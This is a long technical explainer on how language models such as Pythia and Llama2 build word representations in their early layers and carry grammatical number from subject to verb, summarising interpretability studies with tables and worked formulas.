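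The links between features are the least tested part of the circuits. Each link indicates that a later feature's activation depends on an earlier feature, but Hanna and Mueller did not run interventions to find out how the earlier features combine. A clause-end detector at "bill" might need both "after" and a verb that can take an object, or either might be enough.

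## What do the first layers do with single tokens?

Hanna and Mueller found most of Pythia's word detectors in the embeddings and the first two layers. This is partly due to Pythia's architecture. The first MLP receives no attention output, so its neurons can respond only to the current token.

### One table row per token

Many transformers run attention first in each layer and then apply the MLP to the result. Pythia runs the two side by side on the same input. Leaving out a normalisation step, the MLP's contribution in each design is:

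attention first: m_i(ℓ) = MLP(x_i(ℓ − 1) + a_i(ℓ))

side by side: m_i(ℓ) = MLP(x_i(ℓ − 1))

The second design is used mainly to save time. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes a larger model with the same layout, cites an earlier project's 15% gain in training throughput.

At layer 0, x_i(−1) is the token's embedding, which contains no position information because Pythia encodes position inside the attention calculation. Pythia's first MLP therefore returns the same vector for "bill" in every sentence and at every position. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to particular word sequences, and left out layer 0 for this reason.

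An engineer could therefore run the first MLP once for every token in the vocabulary, save the results in a table and delete the MLP. Graef (2024) proposed this in *Transformer tricks* to speed models up. In Pythia-6.9B, each token's row would hold four vectors of 4,096 numbers: its query, its key, its value, and the sum of its embedding and MLP output. The model would read those 16,384 numbers instead of about 185 million weights. This would save at most 3% across the whole model, because the other 31 layers depend on context and still have to run.

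The trick works less well in Mistral-7B, which runs attention before the MLP. The table can hold only the queries, keys and values. The first MLP, with 176 million weights, has to stay in the model because its input already includes information from earlier tokens.

Even in Pythia, the residual stream after layer 0 depends on more than the current token, because layer-0 attention adds information from earlier tokens. Feature 0/8234, the detector for "the", comes from this stream. It could have responded to earlier words, so the model learned a feature that doesn't depend on them. But the layer-1 MLP is the first that can combine "bill" with an earlier word.

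In models that run attention first, the first MLP can use context and sometimes does, so a first layer can do more than look up tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to broad properties of the surrounding text. The method treats the combined output of several attention heads as a linear summary of that text. Such a summary is probably more useful for recognising the kind of text than for working out which noun is the subject.

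### Neurons that respond to one token

Token detectors are also common in models whose design doesn't require them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models from Meta that run attention first. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions:

- one to five tokens could account for nearly all its activity;
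- it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared;
- those tokens together caused at least 95% of its activations.

This test is stricter than reading the texts on which a neuron is most active, because it also rules out neurons that fail to respond to their token or that respond to others. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, 5,351 neurons passed. They are a small minority, since each layer has more than 35,000.

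No single layer has detectors for the whole vocabulary. In the 66-billion-parameter model, the detectors in any one layer covered at most 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together covered more than 10,000. Each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below had not. Many of the other neurons in the first half of the network stayed inactive throughout a test on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including more than 70% of the neurons in some layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers process a limited set of simple patterns, so a large model has enough neurons to dedicate one to each of some patterns. They searched for token detectors mainly in the lower half of each model, so their counts are stronger evidence that detectors exist there than that they are absent from the upper half.

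More than 80% of the detectors wrote a vector pointing away from the tokens that activated them. For example, one neuron that detected "title" raised the score of "holder" as a next token and lowered the score of "title". Such neurons cancel part of the word's embedding in the residual stream. The model predicts the next token, so information about the current one becomes less useful once later layers have used it.

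In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether such neurons are accidents of one training run. They compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights and looked for neurons active on the same text in every copy. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized copy met their threshold. Neurons for single tokens were the most common type among these, and most of them were in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe them as extending the embedding, much as Graef's table does.

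### From tokens to phrases

The early layers also contain neurons for short sequences. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 64 layers with an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers they found a neuron that was active on "ing" when it completed "Trending", and three that were active on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They introduced the term "de-tokenization" for this conversion of tokens into more meaningful units.

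Their examples were informal, and they gave no counts by layer. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by the texts that activate them most strongly, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active.

The Pythia study by Gurnee and colleagues shows how misleading a neuron's most strongly activating texts can be. A layer 1 neuron in Pythia-70m was active on "factors" in "prime factors", but also on many unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of one group of German words. Someone who read only those 20 texts would have called it a German word detector.

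Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound terms whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". In layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B, they found neurons that responded to each compound but not to either word in other combinations. Almost all of these neurons also responded to unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence, because few other phrases activated all three. This is an example of superposition in a real language model, and patterns in the weights suggested that superposition was heaviest in the first quarter of the layers.

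Searching for dedicated neurons will therefore miss many of the words and phrases that a model recognises. SAEs have since become the more common tool for finding them. Other recent work traces how a word forms, rather than listing what early neurons respond to.

### Joining the pieces of a word

Detokenization matters most when the tokenizer splits a word. "Unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which means much alone. To see the process in a case where the right answer is known, researchers take a word that has its own token and force the model to read it in pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did this in Llama2-7B, a model from 2023 with 32 layers. With "poor" split into "po" and "or", the process goes roughly like this:

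1. The model looks up one embedding for "po" and another for "or". The embedding for "or" is the same as it would be in "err" + "or".
2. Layer 0 processes the two pieces largely separately.
3. At layer 1, a few attention heads copy a weak signal from "po" to the position of "or".
4. The layer-1 MLP combines that signal with what is already there for "or". The result is closer to the vector that the single token "poor" would have produced.
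5. The next few layers complete the word, still at the position of "or".

The model can represent the whole word only at its last piece, because attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones. At "po", the word could still turn out to be "polite".

### When the whole word becomes readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) had already shown that models build such word representations. They first tested whether Llama2-7B distinguishes real words from invented ones. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" in place. A classifier then labelled each item as a word or nonword based on the four most similar vectors in its training data.

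The classifier performed near chance on vectors from the first few layers. Its accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last piece of longer words, so the signal appears mainly once the word is complete. If the classifier had merely learned which pieces often occur together, it should have done better on that piece.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether they could read the word itself from the model's vectors. They artificially split words that have their own token and checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to that word's embedding than to any other. This was true for most words from about layer 8, and for more than 80% at the peak, around layer 15. With typos instead of clean splits, it was true for about 40%.

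Words that are split into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. A separate test for these words inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt, where the model had to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B produced the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the correct word, so either the model doesn't combine every word into one vector or the test can't always detect it.

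Kaplan and colleagues also tested which parts of the model combine a word's pieces. Attention from the last piece to the one before it was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. In later layers, the MLPs produced vectors resembling the whole word. When the researchers removed just those MLP outputs, in about 5% of the layers, for words like "eating" (split into "eat" and "ing"), the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs made little difference.

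The removal also affected what the model could do with the word. When the researchers split country names and asked the model for the capital, its accuracy was 88%. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed the ones carrying the country's name.

### Separating the signal from the combination

To find which components start the process, Busigin and Pinter scored each split by the cosine similarity between its vector at layer 30 and the vector for the unsplit word. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. "Po" + "or" scored 0.91, but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48. The score also tracks the model's predictions. The top prediction for the next token was the same as for the unsplit word in 78% of the highest-scoring fifth of splits, compared with 24% of the lowest-scoring fifth.

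A bad split can make the model misread the last piece. After "advance" + "d", Llama2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were starting "draft" or "diet".

The main experiment used pairs of words that share one piece, where the pieces of one word join well and those of the other join badly. For example, "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" end in the same piece, so any difference at "or" must come from information arriving through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the layer-1 attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the vector's starting similarity and the similarity reached in the successful run.

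The reverse case used pairs like "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", which share the first piece. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP determines the result of combining it with the last piece.

Layer-1 attention also connects ordinary neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter ran a control with pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so the heads involved have a much larger effect on word pieces than on separate words.

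Llama2-7B runs attention before the MLP, so it could start joining pieces at layer 0. Swapping components there had no effect, which suggests the model learned to process each piece alone first. Removing the layer-0 MLP output did about as much damage as removing the one at layer 1, so this first step matters.

Busigin and Pinter measured something different from Kaplan and colleagues, whose results seem to place detokenization much later. Busigin and Pinter asked when the vector contains enough information for later layers to produce the right word. By layer 2, copying the whole residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues asked when the vector is closer to the word's embedding than to any other. The stream at "or" starts out as the embedding of "or", so "poor" has to outweigh it before that test succeeds.

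The studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an internal lexicon, though a soft one that may store a word in several places. Busigin and Pinter argue that it combines the pieces continuously. When they scaled the layer-1 MLP output from zero to its normal strength, similarity to the unsplit word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and weakening a stored vector would probably also have a gradual effect. Changing the strength of the incoming signal from "po" would be a better test.

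### How many layers it takes

Longer words take more layers, but not in proportion to their length. In Llama2-7B, two-piece words needed two layers above layer 0 to pass the 80% mark, and six-piece words needed six. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all middle positions with those from a failed split, similarity at the last piece dropped by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

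All twelve models tested showed the same division between attention and the MLP, but at different depths. For some of these models, the table gives the first layer at which copying the residual stream closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Number of layers | Position encoding | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 |
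| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | rotary | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 14 |

Rotary encoding gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Models with learned encodings add a vector for each absolute position to the embedding, and must compute from these vectors which token came just before. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why these models take longer, but haven't tested the explanation. The order of attention and MLP doesn't seem to matter much, since GPT-J and Pythia run them in parallel while Llama 2 and Gemma run attention first.

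Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B reach the mark at the same layer, although Pythia-6.9B has twice as many layers. Joining two pieces seems to take a roughly fixed number of layers within this family. If depth were measured as a fraction of each model's total layers, the process would appear to happen twice as late in the smaller model.

These early layers already indicate whether a split word will join successfully. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average layer-2 vector of failed splits from that of successful ones, and scored new splits by how far their vectors pointed in the resulting direction. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The task was fairly easy, though, because they kept only the best and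 worst fifths of the splits.

All these splits were artificial. Rare words and names with no single token most need joining, but this method can't test them because there is no unsplit version to compare with. The repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues covers such words, but it doesn't show whether the same layer-1 steps join their tokens.

### "Dogs" is plural before it is a subject

Token detectors can encode grammatical information without using context. "Dogs" is plural in every sentence, so the model can store that fact in the token's row of the embedding table. Researchers have found a feature for plural nouns as early as layer 0.

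Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes at every layer of 25 models, covering six languages, to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, accuracy was about 90% to 100% from the first layer to the last. In Turkish, where words take many more forms, it was around 80% to 90%. To check for memorisation, they gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The inflection probes were more accurate than these controls by 40 to 60 percentage points.

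Probes could also easily predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the early layers, but they became less accurate with depth. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. This is consistent with the cancelling neurons in OPT, but the probes did no better than the controls on this task, so they may owe much of their accuracy in the early layers to memorising word forms.

Early layers also separate kinds of function words. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) found that a few neurons in each MLP use negative values, before the activation function is applied, to tell apart similar inputs, especially determiners and prepositions. Preventing these neurons from going negative lowered scores on two grammar benchmarks much more than disturbing other neurons enough to cause the same general loss of accuracy. The effect was strongest in the early layers, and a study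 that only records when neurons are strongly active would miss it.

Individual token detectors can also respond to several grammatical forms of the same word. Some of the OPT neurons found by Voita and colleagues respond equally to "title" and "titles", and one responds to "he", "him" and "himself". The pronoun neuron's output therefore lacks the clue to grammatical role that "him" carries, and that information has to reach later layers another way, for example through the embedding.

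Most nouns carry no such clue to their grammatical role. The table has the same row for "dogs" in "The dogs chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dogs", so the first MLP can't supply the role that the embedding lacks. Detokenization doesn't supply it either, because it uses context only to establish which word is present, so "po" + "or" becomes "poor" wherever the word appears in the sentence.

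In Pythia, the layer 1 MLP is the earliest that can help work out the role. If the verb is split into several tokens, the model may first have to join them, which takes until about layer 3 in the Pythia models that Busigin and Pinter tested. That is a reason for the model to identify words before assigning roles. But verbs like "signed" and "knew" are common enough that they probably have their own tokens, so joining tokens doesn't explain why so many role features for the garden path sentences appear at layers 3 and 4 rather than layer 1.

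## How does the number of a subject reach its verb?

A model can identify "keys" as plural from the token alone, but whether "keys" determines the form of a verb depends on the sentence. It does in "the keys to the cabinet are old" but not in "the cabinet with the keys is old". Researchers can therefore use subject–verb agreement to trace how a property of one word becomes a property of the sentence.

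A left-to-right model chooses the verb form before the verb appears. After "the keys to the cabinet", it has to make "are" more probable than "is", and it computes both probabilities from the residual stream at "cabinet". That takes at least three steps:

1. Something in the stream at "keys" has to mark the noun as plural.
2. Attention has to carry that mark to "cabinet".
3. Something in the stream at "cabinet" has to raise the scores of plural verb forms.

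"Cabinet" is also a noun, and its number is already in the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the verb. Researchers call such a noun a distractor. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is".

### Two routes across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues tried out their circuit method on agreement in Pythia-70m, using four kinds of sentence.

| Structure | Fragment | Verb forms compared |
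|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

Each fragment has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The secretary near the cars". A feature's score here estimates the effect of replacing its value with its value in the partner, rather than with zero. Features unrelated to number should therefore score close to zero.

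In the simple sentences, early-layer features detect whether the noun is singular or plural and feed into later features that promote one verb form. These later features activate on anything that makes a singular or plural verb likely. Agreement within a relative clause works in much the same way, because the subject, "managers", comes right before its verb.

When a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, the circuit has two routes. Both start with embedding and MLP features for the number of the main subject. In one route, these features promote matching verb forms in general. The other route also involves features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and it carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb.

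In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share more than 85% of their features. Linguists treat "that the managers like" and "near the cars" as different structures, but Pythia seems to process both as material that separates a subject from its verb. That category is still syntactic, but it is broader than either relative clauses or prepositional phrases.

Marks and colleagues measured the faithfulness of these circuits only from layer 2 upwards. Features in the earlier layers mostly handle specific tokens, so a circuit found with one set of nouns would lack the early features for another set. Hanna and Mueller found the same division between early and later layers with garden path sentences, using a different measure.

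Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, although the labelled circuit for relative clauses reproduced much less. When the nodes were neurons instead of SAE features, reproducing half of the behaviour took about 1,500. This comparison overstates the advantage of SAEs, because some of the nodes in their circuits are error terms, each containing everything that an SAE missed at one place in the model. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough on the same benchmark when a better method selects them.

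### Finding the features that carry number

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the same model in more detail. They used three of the sentence sets from Marks and colleagues, added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, and trained their own SAEs. A name like 0:mlp:134 stands for feature 134 of the SAE for the layer-0 MLP, and "attn" in other names stands for attention.

To narrow down thousands of features, they first looked for ones whose activations differ between singular and plural sentences. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, a statistic that compares every value in one group with every value in the other:

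δ = (pairs in which the plural value is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

A delta of 1 means every plural value is above every singular one, −1 means the reverse, and values near 0 mean the groups overlap heavily. Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 5 and 6 in three plural sentences and 1, 2 and 5 in three singular ones. Of the nine plural-singular pairs, the plural value is higher in seven, lower in one and equal in one, so δ = (7 − 1)/9 = 0.67. Solinsky and Pakhomov required a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7, so they would have narrowly excluded this feature. Because the statistic uses only the order of the values, one extremely high activation can't produce a large delta by itself.

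They then tested whether changing a feature affects the verb, using 367 pairs of verb forms. They did not rely on "is" and "are" alone because those verbs also help to form tenses, as in "is running", so a feature that affects "is" could have more to do with tense than with number. For each pair, their measure takes the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's, and it gives more weight to verbs that the model is likely to use in that sentence.

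Both tests matter, as feature 4:mlp:961 shows. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value at the last word of fragments like "The man that the dog sees", plural verbs became much more likely. But its value normally follows the number of "dog", not of "man". So the feature can change the verb after "sees", but the model doesn't use it to make that verb agree with "man".

These are the main features that passed both tests. "We" is the embedding matrix, and "wu" is the matrix that converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

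| Feature | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| we:1173, we:97 | subject noun | plural noun |
| 0:mlp:134 | subject noun | plural noun |
| 2:attn:1119 | word after the subject | higher after a singular noun, inhibits 4:attn:429 |
| 2:attn:4007 | word after the subject | higher after a plural noun, promotes 4:attn:429 |
| 4:attn:429 | last word before the verb | promotes plural verbs after a plural main subject |
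| 5:attn:966 | last word before the verb | promotes plural verbs |
| wu:3016 | output | singular verb forms |
| wu:2871 | output | plural verb forms |

Solinsky and Pakhomov also mention a feature for a plural subject of the main clause but don't give its index. The best match is 4:attn:429, which the paper once misprints as 4:mlp:429. The model uses this feature only when other words separate the subject from the verb.

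The features for plural nouns still depend partly on word meaning. Feature we:108 is strongest on words for people, such as "farmers" and "voters", and we:1173 on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "screws". At the output end, wu:2871 promotes plural verbs in general, including the French "sont" and the Portuguese "são", which both mean "are". The model thus first represents number separately for different groups of nouns, and later with a signal that covers most verbs.

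### From layer 0 to layer 5

To measure a link between two features, Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped the first feature's value between a singular and a plural sentence and recorded the change in the second. For a plural sentence, the strength of the link is

strength = (E_swapped − E_plural) / (E_singular − E_plural)

where

- E_plural is the second feature's normal value in the plural sentence;
- E_singular is its normal value in the singular sentence;
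- E_swapped is its value in the plural sentence after the first feature has received its singular value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5:attn:966 is 8 after "The dogs that the woman sees" and 0 after "The dog that the woman sees". If setting 0:mlp:134 at "dogs" to the value it has at "dog" lowers 5:attn:966 to 2, the strength is (2 − 8)/(0 − 8) = 0.75. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the same average strength across the relative-clause sentences. A feature that depends only on the noun thus strongly influences a verb feature five layers later and several words to the right.

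However, these strengths aren't separate shares of the effect. Eight embedding features in Pythia each shift the verb towards the singular in these sentences, with strengths from 0.20 to 0.64. The strengths add up to 3.6, although a total of 1 would already be a complete change from plural to singular, so the features must overlap a great deal. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some signals that belong together. For example, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 have almost the same effects on later features.

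The route that number takes from subject to verb depends on the distance between them. In "The man that the dog", the subject of the next verb is "dog", the last word, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. When a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, one route goes directly from the subject to the last word before the verb. A single attention head in layer 5 carries 56% of the effect for the link between 0:mlp:134 and 5:attn:966.

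In another route, attention at layer 2 copies the number to the word right after the subject, such as "that". Attention at layer 4 then copies it from there to the last word, where it affects 4:attn:429. In part of this route, a plural noun inhibits 2:attn:1119, which would otherwise inhibit 4:attn:429. Even in the long relative clauses, all the important features were at the subject, the word after it or the last word.

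The longer route also causes errors. After a plural main subject, 4:attn:429 is active on every word of the relative clause, even when the clause has its own singular subject. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but 4:attn:429 pushes it towards the plural. Removing the feature there made singular verbs more likely. The feature seems to record that the main subject is plural, but not which verb should agree with it.

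### Why plural is marked and singular mostly is not

The features Solinsky and Pakhomov found on nouns are almost all high for plurals. Only one of their four sentence sets, the one with long relative clauses, produced any for singular nouns. In Pythia, singular verbs appear to be the default. wu:3016 promotes singular forms wherever a verb is likely, and a plural noun works mainly by suppressing wu:3016. Direct promotion of plural verbs has a smaller effect.

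Linguists call this kind of coding privative, meaning that one value has a mark and the other has none. English nouns work the same way, since the plural "keys" has an ending and the singular "key" doesn't. In present-tense verbs, however, the singular has the ending, as in "runs", so Pythia's coding does not simply copy the spelling of both nouns and verbs.

To check larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b and tested every feature. The table shows how much each model's strongest plural feature affects the verb, using the same measure of strength. "To singular" means giving the feature its singular value in a plural sentence, and "to plural" means the reverse.

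| Model | Feature | Across relative clause, to singular | Across relative clause, to plural | Across prepositional phrase, to singular | Across prepositional phrase, to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | we:97 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | we:533 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | we:440 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All three models have mainly plural features, and the only singular one in this test was in Llama. The larger models have fewer of them, with one dominant feature each. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark changes the verb more than adding it does, but in Llama adding it has the larger effect. These tests cover only the embeddings, so they show how the larger models mark number on a noun but not how the number reaches the verb.

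An SAE could make number look more privative than it is. Its features represent departures from a baseline, and if singular nouns are common enough to shift that baseline towards them, only plurals will need a feature. Evidence from neurons helps to rule this out because it doesn't involve an SAE.

### Ten neurons, one head and eight more neurons

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the same steps in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers. They used fragments such as "The guard near the doctors", with 400 pairs for finding the circuit and 192 others for testing it. The resulting circuit is very small:

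- ten neurons at the subject, in the MLPs of layers 1 to 12;
- head 7 of layer 13, which copies the number to the last word before the verb;
- eight neurons at that last word, in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15.

Their measure is the agreement gap G, the average of log(p(correct form) / p(incorrect form)). In the normal model it is 3.48, so the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. From this they calculate two scores for any set of components:

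necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

where

- G_average is the gap after every component in the set has received its average value, which removes the information about this particular subject;
- G_swapped is the gap after the components have received their values from the partner sentence, with the other number;
- G_partner is the gap when the model processes the partner sentence itself, still scored by the verb that suits the original sentence.

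For the full circuit, G_average is 0.76 and G_swapped is −2.29. G_partner is −3.48. Necessity is therefore (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%, and sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. "Sufficiency" here means that changing the 18 neurons and the head has most of the effect of changing the subject. It doesn't mean that they could produce agreement by themselves, because the rest of the model keeps running.

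When Yao and colleagues included all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 115,000 of them, the scores rose only to 83% and 88%. The 18 neurons therefore account for nearly all of this route's effect. The researchers chose the circuit partly by hand, adding some neurons to an automatic ranking and then removing three that made little difference. They don't claim that it is the smallest or best possible circuit.

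The circuit also leaves out the layer-0 MLP. Replacing that MLP's output at the subject with an average cut the probability of the correct verb by more than half, but the same replacement at layer 5 had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may create the number signal, which the ten neurons then strengthen. This suggestion fits the position of 0:mlp:134 in Pythia-70m and the lexical role of the first MLP in these models.

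Most of the head's effect on the verb comes from a single direction in its output, which has 256 numbers before the model converts it for the residual stream. Yao and colleagues trained a method to find the direction that best changes the verb when they swap only that part of the output between partner sentences. This direction alone had a necessity and a sufficiency of about 71%, slightly more than the whole head. Swapping or averaging everything except that direction barely affected the verb.

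The eight neurons at the last word convert the signal into verb forms. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and about zero after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another in the same layer is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". Five of the eight work against agreement, and removing all five widened the gap by about 25%.

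Number is thus privative at the noun (only plural is marked) but not at the verb. All ten neurons at the subject are active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular ones, which supports the SAE results from the smaller model. At the last word, some neurons are specific to singular.

Single heads that carry number also exist outside the Pythia family. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports one in Gemma 2B that works for both English and Spanish. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 languages and reports agreement heads that are partly shared among them.

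### New sentences

Yao and colleagues chose the circuit using sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other sentences. The Wikipedia set has 80 real sentences, each paired with one written by hand.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
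| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | not reported | 42% |

Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with new subjects, new verbs, extra adjectives and opening phrases such as "At the office". The circuit therefore doesn't depend on particular words or on the subject's exact position in the text.

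The circuit does much worse when an adverb comes before the verb, although the model still strongly prefers the correct form, so other components must contribute more in those sentences. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only after a noun phrase. The circuit still works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb, so the relevant phrase would have to be the complete subject. The subject ends at "liked" in this fragment and at "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors". If so, the last step depends on a boundary in the sentence, much like the clause-end features in the garden path circuits. One way to check would be to search for different neurons at an adverb such as "often".

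### How the circuit changes during training

Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit as it formed because Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in training. At steps 256 and 512 of 143,000, the models always favoured singular verbs, whatever the subject. So the singular default appears before agreement, and the models then have to learn when to override it.

Pythia-1b had learned agreement by about step 2,000, when it got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. The mechanism kept changing long after that. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject and counted how many they needed for necessity and sufficiency to both reach 50%.

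| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Strongest head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 |

The smaller sets are mostly subsets of the larger ones. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end. This function seems to have become concentrated in neurons that already performed it. As a different head became the main one, these neurons came to act through it.

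Ten training runs of Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, mostly show the same trend. In nine of them, the number of neurons in the circuit fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The tenth ended with 255. Late in training, it had a sudden setback in which it lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it. In another run with a setback, the circuit grew and then shrank again.

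The strongest head changed in six of the ten runs, to one in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The task therefore doesn't determine the exact layer at which number moves to the verb, but the move still happens late. At the end of training, the strongest heads in these runs were between layers 16 and 23, at an average relative depth of 83%, and the strongest head in Pythia-1b is at 81%. Yao and colleagues have no tested explanation for why the circuits shrink or the heads change.

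### Subjects or just plural nouns?

The neurons at the subject may respond to plural nouns whether or not they are subjects. Yao and colleagues measured these neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, such as verbs and adjectives. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 for plural nouns, −0.10 for singular nouns and −0.11 for the other words. The other neurons behaved similarly, and Yao and colleagues call them plural detectors.

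Every word in this test came right after an initial "The", where a noun is very likely to be a subject, so the neurons could be detecting either plural nouns or plural subjects. Distinguishing the two requires testing the same neurons on a plural object, such as "guards" in "The farmer thanked the guards". If they are as active there, they respond to the word's number and not to its role.

In Pythia-70m, 0:mlp:134 can't detect subjects, because the first MLP receives only the current token. In "the key to the cabinets", 0:mlp:134 is active on "cabinets" rather than on the subject, "key".

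Something else must therefore select the right one, and attention is the natural candidate. If the model marks subjects, the mark could be part of the key vector at "keys", which would raise the head's attention to that word.

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for such a mark in the layer-5 head that carries most of the link to 5:attn:966. They trained an SAE on the head's queries and keys, then removed its 1,024 features from the query one at a time. For about 11.0% of the features, removal weakened the link by more than half. The same was true for 11.6% of randomly chosen directions, so the SAE had not isolated anything specific to subjects. They gave up on this approach, and the selection step remains unexplained in the model whose agreement circuit they know best.

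Yao and colleagues measured where the head in layer 13 of Pythia-1b gets the subject's number. Swapping only what the head receives from one position gave a score of 0.38 for the subject, 0.18 for the preposition and 0.02 for the distractor. The preposition's share grew during training. This resembles the indirect route in Pythia-70m, where the word after the subject stores a copy of the number.

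The low score for the distractor doesn't measure how much the distractor's number affects the head. The partner sentences differ only in the subject, so the distractor's number is the same in both and cancels out. The model's remaining errors all occur in sentences where the two nouns differ in number, which suggests that the distractor's number still has some effect.

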